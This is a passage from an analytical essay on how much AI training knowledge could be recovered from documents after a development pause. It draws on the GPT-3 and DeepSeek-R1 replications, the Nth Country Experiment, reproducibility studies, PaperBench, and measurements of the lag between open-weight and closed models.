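Cottier also estimated how much time the two teams would have saved if someone had already published suitable training code. His best guess is two months for EleutherAI (range: one to six months) and two weeks for Meta (range: one to six weeks). Meta's engineers could write much of the code they needed, whereas EleutherAI had fewer experienced people to do it.

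Those figures probably overstate the gap in experience, because most of EleutherAI's contributors worked far less than full time and so took more calendar time over any task. Still, a team probably gains less from a document when it could work out more of the contents alone. An archive of working code would therefore help newcomers more than it would have helped Meta. For the same reason, Meta's success with little more than a paper is weak evidence that newcomers could do the same.

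Money can make up for some missing experience. Cottier's simple model of a replication budget is

budget = *Q* × *c* × *D* × *K* / *U*.

*Q* is the number of operations in the final run, and *c* is the rental price per operation when the processors run at full speed. *D* is the fraction of that price the team pays, which is lower if it owns its processors. *K* is the total computing power used, including trials and failures, divided by the amount used in the final run. *U* is the share of the processors' top speed that the team achieves.

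For GPT-3, *Q* × *c* was about $820,000 in 2022. A leading laboratory might pay 30% of the rental price, use twice the computing power of the final run (*K*) and reach half of top speed (*U*), for a total of about $1 million. A less experienced team might pay 63%, use five times the final run's computing power and reach 30% of top speed, for about $8.6 million. Owning hardware explains a factor of about two in the difference. The remaining factor of about four comes from *K* and *U*, which depend mostly on skill.

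In his published summary, Cottier puts the budgets at about $2 million for a team that only the top few laboratories could field, and $10 million for four people with two years' experience between them. He chose these values to be plausible and did not measure them. Even the weaker team had already trained models with at least a billion parameters, so lack of skill would cost complete newcomers more than four times as much, at least until they had trained a few models of their own.

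### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains that the company trained it to do this with reinforcement learning. Its scores rose with more training and with more time to think. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems in a single attempt, while the company's earlier GPT-4o solved 12%.

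OpenAI did not publish the algorithm or the data behind o1. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly for "competitive advantage". In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison took this to mean that OpenAI did not want other developers to train their models on that reasoning.

DeepSeek released R1 four months later, with a report on how it worked. The core of the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is an algorithm called GRPO, which repeats four steps:

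1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward *r*, mainly for being correct.
3. The software compares each reward with the others in the group: advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the rest less likely. A limit called the clip stops any one update from going too far.

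DeepSeek first applied this to a base model, one that had only been pre-trained, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Further stages of training made its answers more readable and produced R1, which scored 79.8%, higher than o1.

From OpenAI's announcement, DeepSeek could have learned only that reinforcement learning on long reasoning works and improves with scale. As with Gopher, this may have been the main thing a strong team lacked. But the work took more than four months, since DeepSeek's researchers had introduced GRPO in an earlier paper on mathematics and had just finished a suitable base model.

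OpenAI's models may also have helped indirectly. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not include them on purpose. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek also says that R1's success did not depend on rivals' output.

### Reproducing R1 from its report

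Many teams that followed R1's published method found that it did not work as well for them. The best-documented attempt is *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which more than 30 people at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong published in March 2025, two months after R1.

Yu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. DeepSeek had applied its own method to the same model and reported an AIME score of 47%. When Yu and colleagues implemented plain GRPO, they got 30%. The model's answers to a question became nearly identical, so it stopped exploring, and the rewards were noisy. The team suspected that the R1 report had left out critical details. They then added five techniques, one after another.

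| Technique added | What it changes | AIME score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | – | 30% | – |
| Overlong filtering | Ignores answers cut off at the length limit instead of marking them wrong | 36% | 6 |
| Clip-Higher | Lets unlikely words gain probability faster | 38% | 2 |
| Soft overlong punishment | Penalises answers gradually as they approach the limit | 41% | 3 |
| Token-level loss | Weights every token equally, so that long answers count for more | 42% | 1 |
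| Dynamic sampling | Replaces questions the model gets entirely right or entirely wrong | 50% | 8 |

The need for dynamic sampling follows from the formula for the advantage. If all 16 answers are correct, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens more often as the model improves, so the useful part of each batch shrinks. A reader could work this out from the R1 report, but would first have to suspect that it mattered.

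The gains are cumulative, so they would probably have differed if the team had added the techniques in another order. AIME is a short contest, so a gain of one or two points may not mean much. The overall result is clearer. With the published method alone, an expert team got about two-thirds of DeepSeek's score, and within two more months it overtook DeepSeek using half as many training steps. This fits the additive model of expertise, in which missing details weaken an AI model but don't prevent a team from building one.

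Some of the missing details had little to do with the algorithm. Yu and colleagues found it hard to write a program to recognise correct answers in every mathematical form, so they rewrote the questions to make every answer a whole number. For example, if the original answer was 11 − 2√6, the new version asked for 11 + 2 + 6. They also warn that small changes to data or settings can grow into large differences, and that the reward during training is a poor guide to scores on new problems. They recommend also watching the length and variety of the model's answers.

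DeepSeek has since explained more about R1, which it submitted for peer review. One reviewer said the company "basically showed its hand", according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* says the clip ratio plays a crucial role and gives its value as 10. The usual value is 0.2, which lets a word with a 1% probability rise to 1.2% before the clip takes effect. ByteDance's team had raised the upper limit to 0.28, which allows a rise to 1.28%, while DeepSeek's value allows a rise to 11%.

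Both teams found the usual limit too tight but disagreed about the remedy. Yu and colleagues kept the lower limit at 0.2 because they expected a looser one to drive some words' probabilities to zero. DeepSeek's value of 10 effectively removes the lower limit, and R1 trained well. Newcomers with both reports would still need to test which setting suited their own model.

Hugging Face began a more literal reproduction, *Open R1*, in three steps. The first was to match the small models that DeepSeek had made by training on R1's answers. The second was to reproduce the reinforcement learning, and the third was to go from a base model to a finished one through several stages. The project completed the first step in May 2025, and its news page had nothing newer a year later. Hugging Face may have lost interest once others had published working systems. But the step it completed was also the one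 that needed R1 itself. According to Open R1's *OpenR1-Distill-7B*, the team trained an existing Alibaba model on 350,000 pieces of reasoning that R1 had written.

### What the replicators had besides papers

None of these teams worked from documents alone, which is the main reason not to treat their results as the minimum that could be recovered from writing. They belonged to an active field, where people could meet at conferences, email each other and change employers.

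Some of this contact is on record. Black and colleagues thank John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, for comments on drafts of their paper. Developers at another company told them privately what data they had used for its Jurassic-1 model. When they could not get Megatron-11B, a released model, to run with the code supplied, somebody told them it was worse than a model they already had, so they could drop it.

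Researchers also took their experience to new employers. Geoffrey Irving, the last author of the Gopher paper, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, a few months before GPT-3 came out. The author list of *DeepSeek-R1* marks five contributors who have left the company's team. It is hard to know how much any of this helped. Comments on a draft probably came too late to affect the training, and someone who changes jobs may keep the old employer's secrets. But an experienced recruit can recognise a bad loss curve without revealing anything confidential. Newcomers after a pause of several decades might have nobody like that to hire.

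The replicators also had access to other developers' models. Meta could query GPT-3 to check its tests, Hugging Face trained on R1's reasoning, and ByteDance started from weights that Alibaba had produced at great expense. The DAPO recipe is useless without a capable base model. Whether newcomers would have these advantages depends on the agreement. The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models, so newcomers could learn from models far stronger than R1. If a stricter agreement destroyed the weights, newcomers would have to start with pre-training.

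Published successes are also a biased sample. A team that fails to reproduce a model has little reason to write a paper about it, so there were probably more failed attempts to copy GPT-3 than the one Cottier found.

These advantages all make papers look more useful than they would be on their own. However, EleutherAI and ByteDance had only what a competitor chose to publish, and newcomers with a laboratory's internal files would start with more information. ByteDance's first attempt scored 17 points below DeepSeek's result, partly because ByteDance lacked details that DeepSeek's staff may well have had in a settings file.

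## Controlled tests of working from documents alone

The teams that copied GPT-3 and R1 had documents to work from, but they could also consult people, hire them and download rivals' models. Measuring how much the documents contributed requires cutting off the other help and seeing how far a reader gets. Few people have tried this. One test concerned nuclear weapons, and the others used machine learning research that needed little computing power.

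### Three physicists at Livermore

In May 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design an atomic bomb from unclassified sources. Robert Selden joined them the following March. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment, after the worry that an unknown number of countries would soon follow the first four nuclear powers.

All three had new doctorates in physics but knew very little about weapons. According to the *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics. Selden could not recall hearing of implosion, the method used in the first American test.

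The rules separated reading from every other way of learning:

- The physicists could use any unclassified document. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) reports that they found a wealth of information in material released to promote civilian nuclear power.
- They could ask the laboratory to run calculations and experiments, but only in writing. Staff replied with results based on techniques in the open literature.
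- Staff never volunteered anything. Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969), in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*, compare them to a New Englander who tells a tourist that the road does go to Boston, but not that he is driving the wrong way.
- The physicists could assume that somebody would make any material in any shape they wanted.

The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took almost three. The physicists mostly worked part-time, so the total was only about three person-years, almost half of it spent on the final report and other documentation. They could have finished sooner, but they chose implosion, partly because it was the more interesting problem. The laboratory's reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results.

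They also misjudged how much they had left to learn. They had a complete design by December 1965 and thought the remaining calculations would take a month or two. The calculations took most of another year and gave them a much deeper understanding. They wrote that they would have submitted the earlier design if they had known. Newcomers to AI training could likewise overestimate or underestimate how much they have left to learn, since they can't tell from an archive how much of it they have understood.

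The physicists recorded every possible leak. When Selden heard a colleague next door mention detonation, for instance, he left the room. He also had an encounter outside the laboratory, whose details the censors removed. It apparently taught him no new facts but made him more confident that he and Dobson had understood how the materials would behave. Newcomers to training AI models could get some of that reassurance by testing their ideas on a small model.

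### How the laboratory judged the bomb design

Although nobody built the bomb, Livermore's staff assessed the design with their own computer programs, which the physicists had not been allowed to use. Two reviewers disagreed with some of the physicists' numbers and concluded that "confidence in the expected yield is unwarranted". But Dobson later recalled a senior colleague saying that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima.

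The historian Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, was sceptical. The censored summary did not show that anyone except the physicists expected the design to work, and Dobson was recalling a remark from decades earlier. Wellerstein suspected that the bomb would have yielded a few kilotons at most. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, has since released the report by Dobson and colleagues, which states that the experiment succeeded, and a State Department notice that called the design workable. The laboratory therefore seems to have believed that the bomb would explode, even if the physicists were too confident about its yield.

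Making the bomb would have required far more people. Frank includes an estimate that a reactor and processing plants for the plutonium would cost $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and would need several hundred staff. A factory making five to ten weapons a year would need about 400 more. Its staff would also have to learn to cast the explosives and machine the metal, as staff in earlier programmes had.

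Nautilus concludes that the obstacle for a new nuclear power is getting plutonium or uranium, not acquiring scientific know-how. That may be true of design, but the experiment could not test manufacturing know-how, because the rules assumed that somebody else had it. Livermore's own early failures, despite its access to Los Alamos's data, are a reason for caution about that conclusion. According to Dennis, one of its first two devices did not even bring down the tower it stood on.

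The experiment is therefore good evidence that people could not forget how to design a simple atomic bomb, but weak evidence about whether they could forget how to make one. The equivalent in AI would be for newcomers to write a sound plan for a frontier training run while someone else guaranteed the cluster and the software. The gap between plan and product is probably narrower in AI because much of the product is software.

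It was also a single trial with unusually able people. The laboratory ranked the three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and Frank, who helped run the experiment, doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. The three saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without a nuclear test, though they said further study might change their minds. If they were right, they could work from documents to a design that others had already shown to work, but would have needed a full-scale experiment for the next step.

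### Re-implementing 255 machine learning papers

The closest equivalent in machine learning comes from Edward Raff, who spent years implementing published algorithms, many of them for a software library he was writing. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) covers his attempts to reproduce 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. He excluded any paper whose original code he had seen before he reproduced it himself. He generally counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims, and 162 papers (63.5%) met that standard.

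Raff recorded 26 features of each paper, and ten of them were significantly related to success. The table gives the results for five.

| Feature | Group | Papers reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Readings needed before he could implement the method | One | 45 of 45 (100%) |
| | Two or three | 70 of 78 (90%) |
| | Four or five | 33 of 57 (58%) |
| | Six or more | 14 of 75 (19%) |
| Hyperparameters | Given, or the method for choosing them given | 138 of 192 (72%) |
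| | Not given | 21 of 55 (38%) |
| Pseudocode (an outline of the program) | Almost as detailed as code | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| | Fairly complete | 67 of 102 (66%) |
| | Short list of steps | 23 of 57 (40%) |
| | None | 58 of 79 (73%) |
| Hardware needed | Consumer graphics processor | 24 of 29 (83%) |
| | Desktop computer | 135 of 213 (63%) |
| | Cluster | 0 of 10 (0%) |
| Authors' response to his emails | Replied | 22 of 26 (85%) |
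| | Did not reply | 1 of 24 (4%) |

The number of readings is a partly circular measure, because people reread a paper when its method is hard to reproduce. The other features are more useful to anyone preparing an archive. Papers with a short list of steps had worse results than papers with no pseudocode, perhaps because the writers relied on the list and explained less in the text. As Raff remembers it, he usually failed because of ambiguous notation, a missing step, mathematics left for the reader to work out, or a "minor" detail that turned out to matter a great deal.

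Raff's email figures make authors look more necessary than they were, which matters because authors may be unreachable after a pause of several decades. He emailed authors about only 50 papers, probably the ones that were giving him trouble. Even if all 22 successes that followed a reply depended on it, he would still have reproduced 140 of the 255 papers, or 55%, without help. Some of the 22 may not have depended on the reply, since authors who answer questions may also write better papers, and Raff suggests that a reply may have motivated him to keep trying.

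A laboratory could preserve some of the benefit of these replies by asking newcomers to work from its records while the experts are still there, and adding the experts' answers to the records.

Publication year made no significant difference to Raff's success in reproducing papers, which is encouraging for old records, but he had modern software and was working while the field was thriving. He reproduced 27 of the 28 papers on deep learning, the branch of machine learning that includes language models, and he suspects that frameworks such as PyTorch made papers that needed a graphics processor easier to reproduce.

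Raff's failure to reproduce any of the ten papers that needed a cluster is more worrying, because he had access to one. He suggests that cluster software may have been less mature, or that the papers left out details such as how the machines were connected and how jobs were scheduled. Ten attempts by one person are too few to be conclusive, and Meta's experienced engineers later reproduced a far larger model on a cluster. But Raff's result is the only one from these tests that concerns many machines working together.

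### How long Raff's successes took

In *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, Raff (2020) later argued that a failed attempt might only be an unfinished one, and borrowed a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. He could date the start and end of 90 of the 162 successes. These took a median of 53.5 calendar days and a mean of 218.8, though he often worked on other things during that time. The longest effort in the original study took four and a half years.

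He estimated how each feature affected the time with the formula

*λ*(*t*) = *λ*₀(*t*) × e^(*β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …).

Here *λ*(*t*) is the rate at which unfinished papers get reproduced after *t* days, *λ*₀(*t*) is a baseline rate, each *x* is a feature of the paper, and each *β* is that feature's weight. Papers he could implement after one reading had a *β* of 1.49, and those that took six or more readings had a *β* of −1.29. Other things being equal, an unfinished paper in the first group was therefore about 16 times (e^2.78) as likely to be reproduced on any given day as one in the second.

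The exact ratio is unreliable because Raff did not know how long he had spent on the failures and gave each one the average time for a success. The spread of times matters more for relearning after a pause. A few papers took so long that the mean was four times the median. If a frontier run depended on several methods, the delay would depend on the slowest one to relearn, unless newcomers could find a substitute.

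### PaperBench

Raff was a single reader with his own interests. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes a more standardised test that OpenAI built later. The test uses 20 papers that a leading machine learning conference singled out in 2024. A person or an AI agent receives a paper and must write code from scratch that reproduces its results, without looking at the original code or anyone else's replication.

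One of each paper's original authors helped to break the work down into a tree of requirements, with 8,316 at the lowest level across the 20 papers. Each of these checks one of three things:

- whether the code appears to implement some part of the method correctly
- whether a particular experiment ran
- whether the results match the paper

An AI judge marks each requirement as passed or failed. The score for a branch is the weighted average of the scores below it, so if one part has a weight of 3 and a score of 80%, and another has a weight of 1 and a score of 20%, the branch scores 65%.

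Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had a doctorate in machine learning or were studying for one. Three people attempted each paper, and whoever had done best after a week could continue for three more weeks. On the three papers with full results, the best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work. OpenAI's o1 model scored 26.6% on the same papers. The model led at first, but its score hardly rose after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day.

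The papers may have contained more than 41% of what a reader needed. The participants had limited time, and even the original authors' code would not be expected to score 100%, because it was often incomplete or contained bugs. In other ways the test was easier than working from an ordinary archive. The researchers left out papers that gave too little detail and supplied authors' clarifications for the rest, so even carefully selected papers evidently needed some explanation from the people who wrote them.

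A low AI score may likewise depend more on the model and how it was run than on the papers. The best model in the main test was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 21.0% across all 20 papers, while o1 scored 13.2%. When the researchers stopped o1 from finishing early and told it to work one step at a time, it scored 24.4% on the same papers.

A high score is better evidence than a low one. If a stronger model reproduces more of the same papers, they must have contained enough information for a reader of that ability, unless the model had already seen the original code in training. The PaperBench scores date from April 2025 and models have improved a lot since, so those scores set only a lower limit on what a reader could recover.

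Some later work uses a cheaper version of the test that never runs the code. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), for instance, uses a subset of the papers and gives agents an hour, so its scores cannot be compared with the human scores. This version is also more lenient. On all 20 papers, o1 scored 43.4% for code that looked right, but 24.4% when it also had to run the experiments and match the results. An AI-written guide to an old training method could therefore look convincing but fail when used.

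PaperBench provides very little evidence about large training runs, because the researchers excluded every paper that needed more than one machine. For grading, they ran each submission for at most 12 hours on a single A10, a modest graphics processor. At its top speed of about 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second, an A10 could perform about 5 × 10^18 operations in 12 hours. Marin's 535-billion-parameter training run used more than 400,000 times as many.

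Under the MIRI draft, experiments of that size would be far too small even to monitor. PaperBench therefore measures skills that people could keep practising throughout a pause and would be least likely to lose.

### Varying the amount of detail

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) systematically varied how much the documents explained, which none of the tests above did. It tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model, GPT-2, in the shortest time. Each record comes with the script that achieved it, so the contest's history is a series of known improvements to working code.

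In each of the 19 tasks, the agent gets the script for one record and tries to reproduce the improvement behind the next. It may also get a hint in one of three formats, ranging from pseudocode to a description like one in a research paper. A simple measure of success is

share recovered = (old time − agent's time) / (old time − new record).

For example, if the old record was ten minutes and the new one is eight, an agent that takes nine has recovered half of the improvement.

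The models available in 2025 struggled even with detailed hints, even though they started with working code and had to make only one set of changes. Some of those changes required fitting the program closely to the hardware, and a description can explain the idea without giving every line of code. The programmers Naur described had similar trouble extending a compiler they had not written.

The same tasks would be more informative with stronger models or human newcomers. If a reader recovered most of an improvement with a detailed description but very little without one, the description would contain knowledge that the reader lacked, and losing it would lower the floor. If the reader did equally well without any description, losing it would matter much less, because the reader could rediscover the improvement from the old script.

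This kind of rediscovery takes unusually little time and compute with GPT-2. Zhao and colleagues chose the contest partly because its training runs are quick, so an agent that misunderstands a hint can try again far more easily than a team running a frontier-scale cluster could.

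## How far the public record trails the closed laboratories

Raff tried to reproduce only published papers. When a pause began, the leading laboratories would also be using methods that nobody outside had read about. If those methods stayed private, anyone relying on the public record would have to restart from an older state of the art than the laboratories had reached.

Outsiders can't list the closed laboratories' secret methods, so researchers measure capability lag instead, which is how long ago closed models first reached the scores that the best open-weight models get now. By most measures, it is a few months. Knowledge lag is how long ago the closed laboratories knew only as much about training as the public can now read. It matters more for the floor and is probably much longer.

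### Measuring the capability lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took that day's best open-weight model and found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months, or 8 ECI points, about the distance from OpenAI's GPT-5 to its GPT-5.5. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found a gap of three months.

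The test for "significantly better" was lenient. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch had required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag would have been six months. The choice of test therefore makes a bigger difference than the reported rise from three months to four.

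*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight and closed models using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores models from different years on one scale. Raschka took an open-weight model's score and counted back to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

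These methods can produce very different estimates of the lag for the same model. Suppose a closed laboratory releases a model on 1 January that scores 100 and another on 1 July that scores 110, and an open-weight model released on 1 August scores 99. Raschka's method puts the open model seven months behind, because a closed model first reached 99 in January. Epoch's method might put it only one month behind, because a one-point difference may not be significant and the January model was still the best in the world until July.

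The measured lag also depends on the date. Moonshot's model was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day every day. The gap had looked smaller on 23 October, when Moonshot first offered the model online. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

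Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the lag in the length of tasks instead. It uses data from METR, an organisation that estimates how long a task, in human working time, a model can finish half the time. Mozilla puts open models about 4.4 months behind. Since the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, they can handle tasks about

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long.

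### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of the lag differ most between public and private tests. Across 17 benchmarks, open models in 2026 were roughly 4 to 6 months behind closed models on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions. The lag on each benchmark was the time between a closed model passing a score threshold and an open model passing the same one. Thresholds were usually set every five percentage points.

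Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that companies can build reinforcement learning tasks that closely imitate a public benchmark. This raises the score more than it improves the model. But hosting problems may explain part of the gap between open and closed models on private tests. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes serve a slightly faulty version.

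Open models also lag further in some skills than in others. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills, as did Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar lag on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

| What the tests measured | When | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
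| General ability (Epoch AI) | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| General ability (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| 17 benchmarks, public questions | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| 17 benchmarks, private questions | 2026 | 8–10 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 |
| Hacking (Barry) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
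| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |

The measures also disagree on whether the gap is shrinking. In the chart *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the gap peaks at 9.8 months in December 2024, with the release of DeepSeek-V3, and later falls to between 2 and 3.5 months. On the 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

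Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended a trend line like the one in that chart and projected that the gap would reach zero on the date in his title. He doubted this projection because the average gap over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On the projected date, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days, using a different index from the same testing firm.

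Cloutier and colleagues think the gap widens and narrows in cycles. A closed laboratory finds a new way to make models useful and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1. In the next cycle, centred on AI agents, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

If that is right, the timing of a pause within a cycle matters a great deal. If a pause had begun in November 2024, between OpenAI's announcement of o1 and DeepSeek's report on R1, the public would have known that reinforcement learning on long reasoning worked, but would have had no detailed account of how anyone had done it at that level.

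### How scores and knowledge come apart

A developer can raise its model's score by distillation, which means training it on a stronger model's answers. *Open R1*, for example, trained on R1's reasoning. Distillation narrows the capability lag but not the knowledge lag, because the developer doesn't learn how the stronger model was trained.

Models that the laboratories haven't released widen both lags. Raschka and Epoch both warn that closed laboratories may have reached a given level well before the public could test it. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They put the delay for Anthropic's Fable at 114 days, assuming the company finished training the underlying Mythos model in mid-February 2026. Adding either delay to Raschka's 93 days gives a lag of 207 to 311 days, or about seven to ten months. This estimate is rough because neither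 delay is for the model that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched.

Developers also release weights without saying how they made them. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI. For example, Moonshot's launch post for Kimi K3.1 Pro describes the model as Kimi K3 with far more post-training, using reinforcement learning across "hundreds of downstream domains", but includes almost nothing a reader could copy.

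Anyone could download the new model on 4 November, but the last long report on how Moonshot trains its models was the July report on Kimi K3. By Raschka's count, K3 was 95 days behind the closed models when its weights came out. So on 3 December the public had weights that matched a closed model from three months earlier, but only an incomplete description of how to train a model that matched one from roughly seven or eight months earlier.

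Scores also don't show how much computation went into training. *How far behind is open-source AI?* put V4-Pro, the larger version of DeepSeek-V4, only 2.2 months behind. Epoch's data put its training at 9.7 × 10^24 operations, less than half the estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released three years earlier. The estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is 5 × 10^26, or about 50 times V4-Pro's. Epoch labels the Grok 4 estimate speculative, but even if it is several times too high, DeepSeek's staff had never run anything close to that size and could not have written about it.

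Someone training secretly during the pause might have little need for knowledge of how to run an enormous cluster. With only a few thousand hidden processors, they would learn more from DeepSeek, which gets good results on a modest budget, than from xAI's notes on running such a cluster. Engineers restarting lawfully after the pause would have the largest clusters in the world and would want those notes.

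The capability lag may sometimes exaggerate the public's ignorance, because a team can know exactly what to do and still have to wait for processors. Cottier thought this was the main reason developers took so long to copy GPT-3. A hardware shortage probably accounts for some of the four-month lag too, although nobody has measured how much.

The closed laboratories have some advantages besides their methods. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that these laboratories could pull ahead by training models continuously on feedback from users. A published description of that technique would help a newcomer only a little without users to provide the feedback.

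A four-month lag also does not mean that the public would catch up four months into a pause. Cloutier and colleagues write that "Nothing stays secret forever", and that may well be true in an active industry, where rivals run their own large experiments, hire one another's staff and study one another's products. A pause under the MIRI draft would stop the large experiments and restrict the research. People could still query the closed models that remained in service, but anything else that was secret when the pause began might stay secret for as long as the laboratories wanted.

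### Flagship models without weights

The public record depends on what companies choose to release, and two of the largest contributors have become more selective. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 in 2024 and of two Llama 4 models in 2025. According to Epoch's data, Meta's April 2026 model, Muse Spark, is available only through an online interface, and Alibaba released the weights of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but not those of Qwen3-Max or Qwen 3.6 Plus.

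A company that does not release a model's weights can also keep its architecture secret, and it may stop publishing the kind of report that came with earlier releases. Training the largest version of Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10^25 operations by Epoch's estimate, and Meta published a count of the failures during the run. If Meta has since learned to handle ten times as many processors, it has less reason to disclose how.

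Other companies have moved the opposite way. Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026, and Moonshot still releases its best models. But the floor depends less on how many models can be downloaded than on how many come with a usable account of how to make them. Ergo added a stronger American model to the public record, but a newcomer could not work out its training data or the failed experiments behind it from the weights.

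### What laboratories have in their own files

Outsiders rarely see a laboratory's internal documents, so there is little evidence about them. Some comes from a discussion of GPT-4.5 that OpenAI recorded in 2025. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, asked how small a team could now retrain GPT-4 from scratch. A colleague who had worked on GPT-4.5 guessed five to ten people, although GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds. Another added that knowing something is possible makes it far easier to do.

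If Cloutier and colleagues' figure is right, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and work at the frontier became a job for a handful of people in less than three years. Much of the skill must have passed into OpenAI's software, datasets and settings, where it could remain after the staff who put it there had left.

But the remark was a guess about OpenAI's own engineers, who would have used tools built for later and larger models and already knew how to use them. Five to ten newcomers with the same files would presumably have a much harder time. The remark is also weak evidence about the last model a laboratory trained before a pause, because nobody would have built a later generation of tools to make that model easy to retrain. If a cheater obtained OpenAI's files, the safest target would be a model a generation or two old.

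Court records give a closer view of what the files contain. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. According to the indictment, which prosecutors expanded in 2025, he had copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account. The trade secrets covered:

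- the design of Google's own AI processors, known as TPUs
- the machines it builds around graphics processors
- the software that makes thousands of chips work together on one training job

The public record covers this part of the expertise badly, as Raff's failed attempts to reproduce papers that used clusters suggest. Google evidently had it written down in enough detail for prosecutors to treat the documents as valuable in themselves. Under the weakest-link model, in which one missing step stops a run, files like these might do more to strengthen the weakest step than another paper on architecture would.

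How much this material would help depends on who had it. Google's successors, with the same chips in the same buildings, could use nearly everything. A foreign government with different processors could borrow the general design but would have to rewrite the software, as Argonne's staff had to do for Intel's chips. The material on graphics processors would be more widely useful, because many other organisations use those chips.

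The Ding case doesn't show that anybody could build a supercomputer from the files. Prosecutors had to prove that the files were trade secrets and that he had taken them. Ding had founded a company in China and circulated a document saying it only needed to copy and upgrade Google's platform. But he had worked on that platform for years, so his confidence may have come more from that experience than from the files. The charges also reflect what he chose to copy. They list nothing about training data or reinforcement learning tasks, though Google must have extensive records of both.

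Losing one laboratory's archive might not be a disaster, because several laboratories have reached about the same level of capability. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on the ECI, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. At least three companies therefore have records of how they reached nearly the same score. Their methods probably differ in detail, so comparing records from more than one company would help a reader see which details mattered.

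### A pause on 3 December 2026

If a pause had begun on the day of Raschka's measurement, how much older would each group's newest complete recipe have been than what the closed laboratories knew privately?

For public readers, a complete recipe means a fully open release, with the data, code and decisions. Three lags add up:

1. Feuer puts Snowball, Marin's fully documented model, 9 to 15 months behind the best open-weight models of similar size.
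2. The best open-weight model was 3 months behind the closed models that the public could use.
3. Those closed models may have been 4 to 7 months old when they came out, going by the delays for Fable and GPT-4.

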